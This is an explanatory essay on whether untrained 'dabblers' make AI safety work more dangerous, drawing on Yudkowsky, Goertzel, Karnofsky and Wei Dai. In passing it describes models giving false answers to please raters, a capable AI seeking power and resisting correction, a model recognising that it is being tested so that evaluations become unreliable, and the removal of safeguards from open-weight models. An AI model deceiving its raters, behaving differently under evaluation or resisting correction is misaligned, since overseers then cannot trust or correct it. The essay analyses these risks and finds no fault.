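# Do Amateurs Make AI Safety Less Likely to Succeed?

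## What counts as a dabbler in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people do this work in their spare time, without a relevant degree, a salary or a supervisor, and people in the field have long disagreed about whether they help. Some argue that making advanced AI safe is so difficult that untrained enthusiasts do damage by trying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued roughly this about people he calls dabblers. Others reply that the field is short of people and that a risk to everyone is everyone's concern. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "amateur" can refer to several different shortcomings and the people it describes do quite different things.

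### Alignment and existential risk

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define it in nearly the same way in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They warn that other authors use definitions not equivalent to theirs.

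Designers can rarely specify everything they want and don't want from an AI system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, such as the approval of human raters. The system can then do well on the stand-in but fail at the real aim, for instance by giving false answers that please the raters. When an ordinary chatbot does this, somebody notices and complains, and the developer retrains it. People who fear a catastrophe argue that such correction could stop working once systems are capable enough. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gain power and resist correction. If it could also out-plan the people in charge of it, they might not get another chance to correct it.

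That is why some people class failed alignment as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defines it in *Existential Risks* as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford group that Bostrom directed, conceded that the term is jargon and that "extinction risk" is clearer to most people. But "extinction risk" leaves out a future in which people survive and have permanently lost control of their affairs.

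Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to set the odds of any of this, and that people who quote a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The best available substitute is to ask informed people a precise question. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the people alive, if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The question included catastrophes well short of extinction and did not single out failures of alignment, but the answers still make it hard to dismiss the worry as a hobby of enthusiasts.

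### A field without a licence

Alignment research has no equivalent of the law against practising medicine without a licence, and the closest proposals would not cover it. The legal scholar Sharma (2025) argued that AI engineers should need a licence before they may build commercial AI products, with standardised training and the threat of losing their livelihood for malpractice. That requirement would not apply to someone who writes a safety paper at home. Another scholar, Bryan Choi, had doubted that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers at all, since the field is young and its members have not agreed on standards. Sharma replied that the field's immaturity is the reason to create a profession, because a professional body would force its members to agree. Both accept that no agreed standard exists.

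Legislators have considered licensing organisations, but the FRONTIER Act would not require individual researchers to hold a licence. The bill, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) described as before Congress in mid-September, would have a Commerce Department official license the independent bodies that check the largest AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the threshold for that tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a certificate in AI safety with Northeastern University and advertises it as the first of its kind. The certificate is voluntary, though it may impress an employer.

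AI safety has little settled content on which to base a settled curriculum. Casper and colleagues call AI evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, an "immature field". People also disagree about what AI safety includes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an everyday engineering problem far removed from extinction. The review left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much alignment work appears without peer review. A person could know either literature thoroughly and be a beginner in the other.

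People usually enter AI safety by customary routes. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published *AI safety fieldbuilding*, suggests that a budding researcher take classes in machine learning (training software on data), read safety papers and apply for a research fellowship. By its count, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that around 2,000 research fellows will go through programmes in 2026. If that is right, the year's trainees may outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field the year before, and any argument about beginners applies to a large share of the people in it.

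### Four kinds of people, four kinds of lack

A *dabbler* is a person who takes up technical safety work without the training, time or feedback it needs, whatever diplomas they hold. A *newcomer* is starting serious training in AI safety, with or without a mentor. An *outside specialist* is expert in another field, such as cryptography or machine learning, and new to AI safety. A *lay participant* is a member of the public who claims a say over a risk but does not claim to solve the technical problem. These categories can overlap. For example, a newcomer who announces a breakthrough after six weeks is also a dabbler, as is a distinguished specialist who underestimates the subject's difficulty.

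"Amateur" can mean that someone has no credentials, no skill, too little time or no pay, and people often lack one of these but not the others. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research roles right away, even with no background in machine learning, which suggests that the field treats credentials as weak evidence of skill. Pay is even weaker evidence. Sharma recounts how AI engineers produced hundreds of tools in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the virus. Studies of the tools found basic errors in how the engineers had trained or tested them, and found none ready for real patients, though some were already in use. These engineers were selling a product, so they were hardly amateurs in the sense of being unpaid, but some plainly had too little time, since they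 had gone from building to deployment within four weeks.

Four invented people show where the definitions hold and where they strain.

A self-taught researcher with no degree in the subject is not a dabbler if she has some training, plenty of time and regular feedback. She might have left a programming job three years ago to live on a small grant, reproducing published experiments and posting new ones for experienced people to criticize. Without that criticism she would be a dabbler despite three years of full-time work, because work that nobody competent has examined can leave a person confidently wrong, and the long hours would only make the mistake bigger.

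A professor of machine learning who is writing a first paper on safety has credentials, pay and a great deal of skill, and counts as an outside specialist. Whether he is also dabbling depends on what he has bothered to learn. Suppose he designs a test of whether a model behaves honestly. In most of machine learning, the thing under test does not change its behaviour because it is under test. Recent language models sometimes do. Casper and colleagues describe an assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in which the evaluator Apollo Research found the model remarking so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. A professor who had missed that literature could run a flawless experiment and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and surveys of AI experts suggest that such gaps are not rare. (If he has spent his career making image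 classifiers robust, though, then on Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad reading he has been working on AI safety all along, and the label "outside" is wrong.)

The hardest case to classify is a programmer who runs experiments at weekends with an AI assistant. The assistant writes most of the code, draws the graphs and drafts the paper, so the paper is poor evidence of what she understands. Whether she is a dabbler depends largely on what she attempts. She may be fully capable of repeating a known result on a small public model, which takes a few free weekends and someone to check the numbers. But to show that a new training method makes models safe, she would have to rule out every more mundane explanation for a good score, and she is a dabbler if she attempts that in the same few weekends. If she is taking a course and not yet publishing, "newcomer" describes her better. According to Casper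 and colleagues, the leading developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and their own staff may struggle to verify the results.

Last, a citizen who campaigns for a law on AI is a lay participant rather than a dabbler, even if she has no technical credentials, skill, time or pay, because she is not attempting technical work. The distinction is less clear when a law has technical parts, as most laws on AI do. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whether that threshold picks out the dangerous ones is a question for specialists. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the act would also count a model's risks as acceptably reduced when its expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A computer scientist has no special authority on how much benefit makes up for a chance of mass death.

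### Building, researching and having a say

The sentence "amateurs do harm" makes a different claim about each of three activities.

The oldest criticism of dabblers is about people who want to build powerful AI themselves. Yudkowsky, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls arguing with "AGI wannabes", people who hoped to create artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. One of them trusted evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by variation and selection, and Yudkowsky had to talk him out of believing that the right measure of fitness would make the AI safe. The danger from such people long looked remote because they would have to build something powerful to cause a catastrophe, but it is less remote now. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, three to twelve months behind the best closed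 ones. An amateur can start from a strong model that a company has already paid for, remove its safeguards and connect it to other software.

A bad safety paper that nobody reads wastes little more than its author's time. To do more harm, it has to persuade someone who then relies on it, take up the time of someone who could have done better work, or contain something that helps make AI more powerful. Whether amateur research is harmful therefore depends partly on how well its readers sort good work from bad.

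Having a say in AI safety is another kind of involvement. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding government safety standards for advanced AI and mandatory independent audits. Consumer Reports doesn't need to know how to align a model to ask for an independent audit. This kind of advocacy could do harm by leading to a bad law or by pushing developers in the wrong direction.

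Technical training gives no special authority on which values an AI system should follow. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) divides alignment into this normative problem and the technical problem of getting the system to follow those values. Researchers have mostly worked on the technical problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, concludes that the field has under-examined what human values are and whose should count. An objection to untrained people doing technical work needs a further argument before it applies to the normative problem.

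### How strong a claim?

Even when they are discussing only research, people who say that amateurs do harm may mean any of three things. The mildest is that amateur work is useless on average, so the field would lose nothing without it. But if a few people produce most of the valuable work, as 80,000 Hours thinks is common, the typical amateur could achieve nothing while amateurs as a group achieve a good deal. A stronger claim is that amateur work is harmful on average, so the field would be better off without it. 80,000 Hours says it has seen recruits do harm, by doing a bad job or putting off potential allies, but judges this much rarer than the good outcomes. That judgment may be biased, since 80,000 Hours itself recruits people, and counting cases cannot settle the question because one large harm can outweigh many small benefits.

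The remaining claim is that amateur work is harmful often enough to discourage. Whether discouraging it does more good than harm depends on who heeds the warning, so the claim can be true when the average effect of amateur work is positive and false when it is negative. Write *H* for the total harm that amateurs do and *B* for the total good. If a warning prevents a share *a* of the harm and loses a share *b* of the good, it is worth giving when *aH* is larger than *bB*. Suppose *H* is 12 and *B* is 20, so that amateurs do more good than harm. A warning that stops half of the harm and a tenth of the good prevents 6 units of harm and loses 2 units of good. If it instead stops a tenth of the harm and half of the good, it prevents 1.2 units of harm and loses 10 units of good. The second pattern is plausible. 80,000 Hours observes that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, since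 they tend to have high standards and good alternatives. It offers no data for this, but if careless people are also the ones who ignore warnings, telling dabblers to stay away could mainly deter capable people who aren't dabblers.

Do people without the training, time or feedback make any of these activities more dangerous by joining in? If so, which ones, and is the harm large and preventable enough that others should discourage them from taking part?

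## The argument that safe AI is too hard for dabblers

### Advice for a hobbyist

In January 2010 a LessWrong reader asked in *Advice for AI makers* whether there was a way to make a friend's attempt to program an AI "less genocidally risky". The friend was about to start and would probably fail, but would ignore anyone who told him not to try. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI, the usual name at the time for a very capable AI designed to be reliably good for humanity, was a "multi-genius-decade sized problem", and that the friend should find some fellow geniuses and spend a decade or two solving it. He added that artificial general intelligence of any kind was also very hard to build, though somewhat less hard than Friendly AI. He called this fortunate, because it explained why the "would-be meddling dabblers" hadn't killed everyone already.

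Another commenter recommended statistics and machine learning for building a useful tool, and fundamental mathematics for working on Friendly AI. A different commenter proposed a device that the program could trigger to kill the programmer, reasoning that if he broke into a cold sweat at every test run, the rest of humanity would probably be all right. The friend wasn't worried, and had told the reader that he couldn't make much difference to the subject and so couldn't create much risk. This is Yudkowsky's point about difficulty, used as a reason to go ahead.

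The discussion then moved to Ben Goertzel, who had far better credentials. He had a doctorate and had written several books. His company, Webmind, had employed up to 130 people and, by his account, had almost finished a general AI when the money ran out. He was also research director of the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he was helping a friend build an AI at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant. A reader asked how the institute could talk anyone out of building such an AI when its own research director was building one. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When someone asked whether he trusted Goertzel's thinking or just expected him to fail, Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence."

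One reader wasn't satisfied, pointing out that Goertzel might help other people get funding, partly because of his position, and that the appointment made the institute look unworried. Goertzel (2010) later gave a more mundane explanation in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He said he took the title while the institute was helping to fund his open-source project, OpenCog, and never directed any other research there. The episode shows that "dabbler" had little to do with credentials, since Yudkowsky, who had no degree, was judging whether the credentialed Goertzel was capable enough to be dangerous.

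### Why trial and error favours dangerous AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained why an unskilled person might be able to build a dangerous AI but not a safe one. He divided Friendly AI into three tasks. The designers must keep the AI's goal fixed while it rewrites its own code, choose something good for it to do, and find a way to specify goals that doesn't end in human extinction. He thought the last task was the hard part. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

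He then listed ways to solve what he called "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". People can try one design after another until something works, without knowing why, and join the pieces into a system that improves itself. They can use directed evolution, which produces capable programs but does not hold their goals steady. Or they can learn to hold a goal steady but choose one that doesn't mean what they think it means. Faster computers let people try more designs, so causing a catastrophe takes less and less brilliance, but he wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI.

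Trial and error works when a failure is visible and the experimenter survives it. A programmer can see whether a new version plays better chess or writes better code, and keep it if it does. But she has no safe way to test whether it would still behave well once it was too powerful to correct.

The asymmetry also gets worse over time. Suppose that a hundred people in the world could build a powerful AI this year and that ten of them could make it safe. The other ninety could do great harm but not the corresponding good. If cheaper computing raises the number who could build one to ten thousand, and still only ten could make it safe, the ninety become 9,990.

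But "not at all" was too strong. Researchers now use a great deal of computing power to run safety experiments on real models and to train some models to check others. The important question is whether computing power makes safety easier as fast as it makes dangerous AI easier, and nobody has measured that.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

Yudkowsky had been an enthusiast himself. In 1997, while still in his teens, he was drawing up proposals for a general AI. A few years later he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it was smarter than people. According to a note on the plan, the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. Garfinkel (2022) found in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008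 or 2010.

By then he knew that an AI might turn out unfriendly, but he didn't feel that it could happen to him. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares his state of mind to that of a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He had argued carefully for pressing on, because other projects cared nothing about safety and would build AI first if he slowed down. In late 2002 he worked out what his 1997 proposals would really have done, and saw that the risk he had argued for taking would have killed him and everyone else. Having the best of the available projects would not have protected him, since he was "not being graded on a curve". He decided that the only thing that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was a rule not to proceed until he positively knew that the ground was safe.

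He lost standing by stopping. He recalls that people trying to build general AI were expected to have code, or at least a start-up that would write code once it had funding. There was no recognised position for someone who intended to build an AI but said he didn't yet know how.

In the comments Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve safety before building AI would probably lose the race to people who just built it. He also thought that safety work without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving first with a plan you don't know to be good. That is a good reason for one person to stop, but it doesn't stop the others. In *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, the mathematical physicist Baez (2011) interviewed Yudkowsky and raised the related worry that the first people to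 create a truly powerful AI might be unrealistic optimists. If so, a warning that only realists heed would leave AI development to more reckless people.

Yudkowsky stopped writing code but still hoped that a small, very able team would one day do it. In a strategy discussion published by Open Philanthropy (2013), he observed that civilisation wasn't handling the problem on its own and described the mission as "just go do it". So he objected to dabblers in those years because they would build before they understood, as he had nearly done.

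### The argument in five premises

Put together, these texts support an argument with five premises.

1. The target is small: of all the AI designs powerful enough to matter, very few are safe.
2. Finding one of the safe designs takes rare skill.
3. People who lack the skill usually can't tell that they lack it.
4. A failed attempt is worse than no attempt.
5. The benefits of involving many people don't make up for the harm.

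If all five premises are true, people without the skill should stay out of the work, and others should discourage them from joining. Later sections test the last four. The premise that the target is small comes first because the others are much weaker without it. By itself, though, it would support the opposite conclusion. If failed attempts did no harm, a small target would be a reason for as many people as possible to try to hit it. Yudkowsky recalls explaining how small the target was to people who answered, "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?" But a losing ticket costs the buyer only a dollar, and he thinks a failed AI would kill everyone.

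### Is the target small?

Goertzel coined the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely. He complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had to construct the argument himself.

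As he reconstructed the argument, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and a mind with roughly human values might not be close enough, because human values are complex and fragile. An AI might also improve itself so fast that nobody could intervene. He found the claim about random minds plausible but doubted the rest, in an essay that IEET, a technology-ethics institute, carries in full. Human values have changed many times and seem to him robust. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

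Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine rests on assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has. He thought people would pass on their values to an AI by interacting with it. He therefore proposed building simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, studying how they behave, developing a theory from the results, and only then deciding together whether to go further. He added that people would also die if speculative worries kept AI from being built, since advanced AI could cure diseases that are killing people now.

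His view of how an AI would learn human values has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers, without first having to write human values down in mathematics. The resulting models are nothing like random draws from the space of minds. They do roughly what people mean on most ordinary requests, and any of them can explain why nobody wants a solar system full of smiley faces.

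But an AI can describe what people want without pursuing it. A model that gives false answers that please human raters is making the smiley-face mistake on a small scale. The experiments Goertzel recommended are also less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, as Claude 4.6 did. And nobody has made the collective decision about whether to continue, which was the final step of his plan.

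The target looks larger when someone can correct a miss. Companies can plainly hit it with an assistant they can retrain next month. Assistants give only indirect evidence about a system that could resist retraining, because people could still switch off every system built so far. The premise is therefore plausible but unproved for the systems Yudkowsky had in mind. The argument against dabblers doesn't need the target to be as small as he claimed, though. Even if a tenth of designs were safe, untrained people would still miss far too often when a miss is fatal.

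Goertzel had also cited Bostrom among the well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. Five years later, in *Superintelligence*, a response to Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) summarised Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI is potentially a major existential risk. Goertzel said Bostrom's remedies included heavy regulation and perhaps restricting the work to a small set of government-approved researchers. Such a restriction would legally exclude dabblers and nearly everyone else.

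### Difficulty as protection

In Yudkowsky's 2010 remark, the difficulty of building a powerful AI protects people from dabblers, while the difficulty of aligning one makes dabblers dangerous. An incompetent builder threatens the world only if aligning is hard and building is easy, because if building is also hard, he will fail to produce a powerful AI.

Training a leading model from scratch is still far beyond a hobbyist. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations gives an idea of the scale. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Cheaper chips and better methods keep lowering the price of any given level of ability, as Yudkowsky expected, but the leading models keep improving too.

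But hobbyists can start by downloading open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a year at most. AI agents that write and run code have removed much of the remaining obstacle. In 2004 a blind prober needed enough programming skill to combine the working pieces, and now he can describe what he wants and have an agent combine them.

So the incompetence of hobbyists protects the world much less than it did in 2010. For now, the limits of the models protect it more. A person who strips the safeguards from an open model and lets it run can do real damage, but can't end civilisation. If a developer trains a model that could end civilisation and releases models as others do now, hobbyists will have something similar within about a year. Developers could withhold the weights, but the protection would then depend on their decisions and their security against theft.

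The same lag means that hobbyists are unlikely to be the first to build an AI capable of escaping human control. The first to do so will probably be a professional at a company with a safety team, and the warning to dabblers was not meant for such people.

### Would the best team do better?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even the professionals would probably fail. One of his objections to the Singularity Institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), removes most of the difference between dabblers and experts. He put the chance of disaster on switching on the institute's AI at more than 90%, even if the institute had a formal argument that the AI would be friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong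 discussion, reproduces the objection in full.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he had reasons for the direction of his estimate. The programmers might formalise their values wrongly, or formalise them correctly and find that the values lead to terrible results. The AI might have sound goals and a faulty model of the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a programmer known for work on cryptography, who had pointed out that cryptographers still publish wrong proofs of security after decades of practice. Above all, Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

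In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky argues that a project must succeed at every critical stage. Suppose there are ten independent stages, and an expert team gets each one right 80% of the time and a dabbler 50%. The experts then have about an 11% chance of overall success (0.8¹⁰), and the dabbler about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The experts are about a hundred times more likely to succeed, but they still fail 89% of the time, and if failure kills everyone, no sensible person would let either of them turn on its AI. Research that raised the experts' reliability to 97% per stage would raise their overall chance of success to 74%. Karnofsky's objection is therefore much stronger against building an AI than against studying how to make one safe.

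A commenter replied that not trying is worse, because somebody will then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. That is a good answer only if nobody can stop others from building one. Karnofsky instead preferred AI that works as a tool, advising people without acting for itself. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or not yet answered in clear writing.

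Yudkowsky has since moved close to Karnofsky's view of expert teams. Watkins (2025), in a hostile essay, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, traces Yudkowsky from youthful excitement about superhuman AI, through the hope of aligning it, to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares for the general public, and the "anyone" in its title includes geniuses.

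Wei Dai worried instead that the experts might not stay sane. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* described the institute's plan to find people with extraordinary mathematical ability, train them in rationality and AI risk, pick out the most committed and trustworthy, and give the best a three-month trial. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai feared that such a team could do harm just by investigating whether a safe design was feasible. Its members might overrate their abilities, be unwilling to abandon years of theory, or grow attached to being the people who save the world. If the team decided to give up, members who disagreed could leave and start their own project with what they had learned.

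None of these failings has much to do with mathematical talent, so a selection test for mathematics won't catch them. Commenters suggested separate teams that only look for faults, as at least one NASA software group had. Dai pointed to cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs and attack each other's, but he expected a Friendly AI project to lack the people and money for this. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was years away from having such a team, and that an AI with more safety effort behind it was surely better than one with less. Dai wasn't persuaded, because he thought safety theory could bring powerful AI sooner and bright people drawn in by the theory might move on to the engineering. He wanted the institute to draw more people into strategy, where he saw no downside to raising interest.

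Dai's worry is a stronger argument against a small, secluded group of geniuses than against outsiders. A contest in which many teams attack each other's designs needs many competent people with no stake in any one design, and a warning that scares off all but a select few makes such people harder to find.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's forecasting record bears on how far to trust his sense of the difficulty, and Garfinkel listed predictions of his that had gone badly. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 his institute was promoting Flare, a programming language that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could. In a 2008 debate he described a small team in a basement using some deep insights, and not much computing power, to build an AI that could reprogram itself.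 AI has since advanced mainly through huge amounts of computing power and data.

Garfinkel called his list of examples cherry-picked, noted that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and stressed that many other experts take the risk from AI very seriously. Someone who makes bold claims early in a new subject will also make more wrong predictions than someone who waits. Garfinkel concluded only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

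Two of the misses matter most here. The first is the basement scenario, which made amateur builders look like the main danger. Yudkowsky was wrong that AI would develop that way, although open-weight models have since made basement projects somewhat more important again. The second is about how rare the necessary skill is. Around 2005 he wrote that he knew people who had understood his theory of general intelligence at the first attempt, could complete its patterns and fill in gaps from a few hints, and still weren't able enough to work on the project. Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the early technical writing. Yudkowsky was judging who was good enough by a theory that seems not to have led to useful work, which is a reason to doubt his estimate of how few people qualify. It is not a reason to think that alignment is easy. If anything, the fact that a very clever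 person spent years on a mistaken approach suggests that it is hard.

### What enthusiasts could do instead

People who accepted the argument and weren't geniuses could still give money. *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* announced a drive in late 2010 in which two donors matched what others gave to the institute. One reader gave $2,700, his entire bank balance, and promised to find more before the drive ended. When another reader asked how he would cope with an emergency, he said he had a credit card with a high limit and paid it off every month.

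Unlike dabbling, giving money pays for somebody's full-time work and doesn't risk the donor building an unsafe AI by accident. But it put the institute in an awkward position, because it was telling enthusiasts that they weren't fit to do the work while asking them to fund it. A commenter in the 2010 advice thread accused the institute of exaggerating the danger to attract donations. A financial motive gives donors a reason to want someone outside the institute to check its claims, though it doesn't make those claims false.

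Such a check was hard to get. GiveWell (2011) told the institute that it had little sense of whether this was the right team, and saw few achievements it would call impressive. In another conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky pressed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the two matching donors, on whether the team could build safety tools or should stick to raising awareness. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and thought that doing nothing was much worse than starting at an imperfect time. His view is a reason to fund somebody, but it doesn't help a donor choose whom. To choose well, a donor has to recognise a skill he lacks, which the argument says a dabbler can't do.

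## Whether beginners can tell that they lack the skill

If dabblers could see that they weren't good enough at safety work, most would stop or ask for help without being warned. So Yudkowsky's argument depends on the skill being rare and on people not noticing that they lack it. His evidence comes mostly from computer security, where people have long designed bad systems with great confidence.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

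Yudkowsky described the skill in two fictional dialogues in 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist called Amber asks a security professional called Coral why secure software should be harder to write than software that doesn't crash. Coral answers that a program that accepts a kilobyte of data can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program can search for one. A programmer therefore learns very little about attacks by watching ordinary use.

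Coral distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from *security mindset*. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one, which many good programmers can do. Security mindset is the habit of asking for a positive argument that a system cannot fail. A person with this habit worries mostly that some step in the argument is false.

An ordinary paranoid who has to protect a computer's passwords hides the password file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral asks why he doesn't use seven keys in seven places. An attacker who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven, so the extra keys add little. Someone with security mindset looks for a way to avoid storing the passwords at all. The computer can keep only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, and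 compare hashes when somebody logs in. Someone who steals the file then doesn't get passwords he can log in with.

Yudkowsky steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. He had once suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. His listener thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that a safe design shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, whether that took a month or a millisecond.

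Coral also describes "happy innocents", who lack even ordinary paranoia. Some of them invent a cipher that combines the message with a short, repeated password, which any competent codebreaker can break. When asked what could go wrong, such an inventor may think he has answered the question by saying that a user who forgot the password would lose the data for ever, because the encryption is too strong.

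Coral thinks that people vary in their talent for the skill and that practice helps a great deal. One professor trained ordinary paranoia by setting an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For the deeper skill, Coral guesses that it would help to write down the facts on which a system's safety depends, without words like "enough" or "too hard". "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two claims that somebody can check: every password is at least as hard to guess as 50 coin flips, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty coin flips have about 10¹⁵ outcomes, so a trillion guesses would succeed about once in a thousand attacks.

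Coral also worries about capable people who assume they lack the talent and never try to develop it. Their modesty doesn't stop overconfident people from going ahead. A general warning to beginners would likewise discourage capable people without stopping the overconfident ones.

### Hiring someone who has it

A beginner who suspects that he lacks the skill could hire somebody who has it. Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI), is mostly about why that fails. In it, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. When she asked its head, Mr. Topaz, whether somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, he replied that of course nobody would program them to give money to just anyone. Amber would like Coral to give him a few tips.

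Coral gives two reasons why an adviser won't be enough. The first is that an adviser lacks authority. Coral optimistically estimates that security adds at least 50% to a novel project's development time, or two years, whichever is less. Whenever the adviser wanted something that would delay the project, she would have to win an argument with a man worried that a rival will reach the market first. Coral would want about three experienced professionals working full time, one of them a co-founder.

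The second reason is that Topaz can't tell whom to hire. Coral borrows the programmer and investor Paul Graham's point that people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so hire someone who merely looks the part. Topaz would likewise choose somebody who sounds sober about risk. Coral points to the many websites that require a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark in every password. They accept "Password1!" and reject four random words, which are much harder to guess. Customers and investors see the rule and conclude that the company takes security seriously.

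Donors faced the same problem when they tried to judge whether Yudkowsky's own institute was any good. The problem is real, but Coral overstates it by assuming that an employer has to judge the skill directly. An employer who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still find out how many of her patients survived. Employers can judge safety researchers this way only if safety work has a comparable measure of results.

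### Small improvements to a hopeless project

Amber protests that raising the project's chance of success from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral replies that help usually multiplies the odds of success and doesn't add percentage points. If the odds in favour are *o* to 1, the chance of success is *o* / (1 + *o*). Doubling the odds has very different effects depending on where a project starts:

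| Starting odds of success | Chance of success | Chance after the odds double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| 15 to 85 | 15% | 26% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 95% |

The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against repeated doublings of the odds. The curve is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral puts Topaz at the bottom, with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against him. Tactful advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but his chance would still round to 0.0%. The same improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to 47%.

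A small contribution to a project far from adequate is worth almost nothing by itself, and a volunteer would do better to look for a project nearer the middle of the curve. But small contributions can compound. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by about a million, which would raise even Topaz's chance of success to roughly 51%, and every one of those doublings is necessary. The curve is therefore a weaker argument against a thousand small contributors than against one. Coral would answer that the doublings aren't available, because Topaz would refuse the expensive ones.

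Mistakes also barely change a project's chance of success when that chance is already tiny. An amateur who halves the odds of a one-in-a-million project lowers its chance of success by 0.00005 percentage points, while one who halves even odds lowers it from 50% to 33%. Anyone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless therefore has little reason to fear that amateurs will make success much less likely, though they might still do harm in other ways, such as speeding up dangerous AI.

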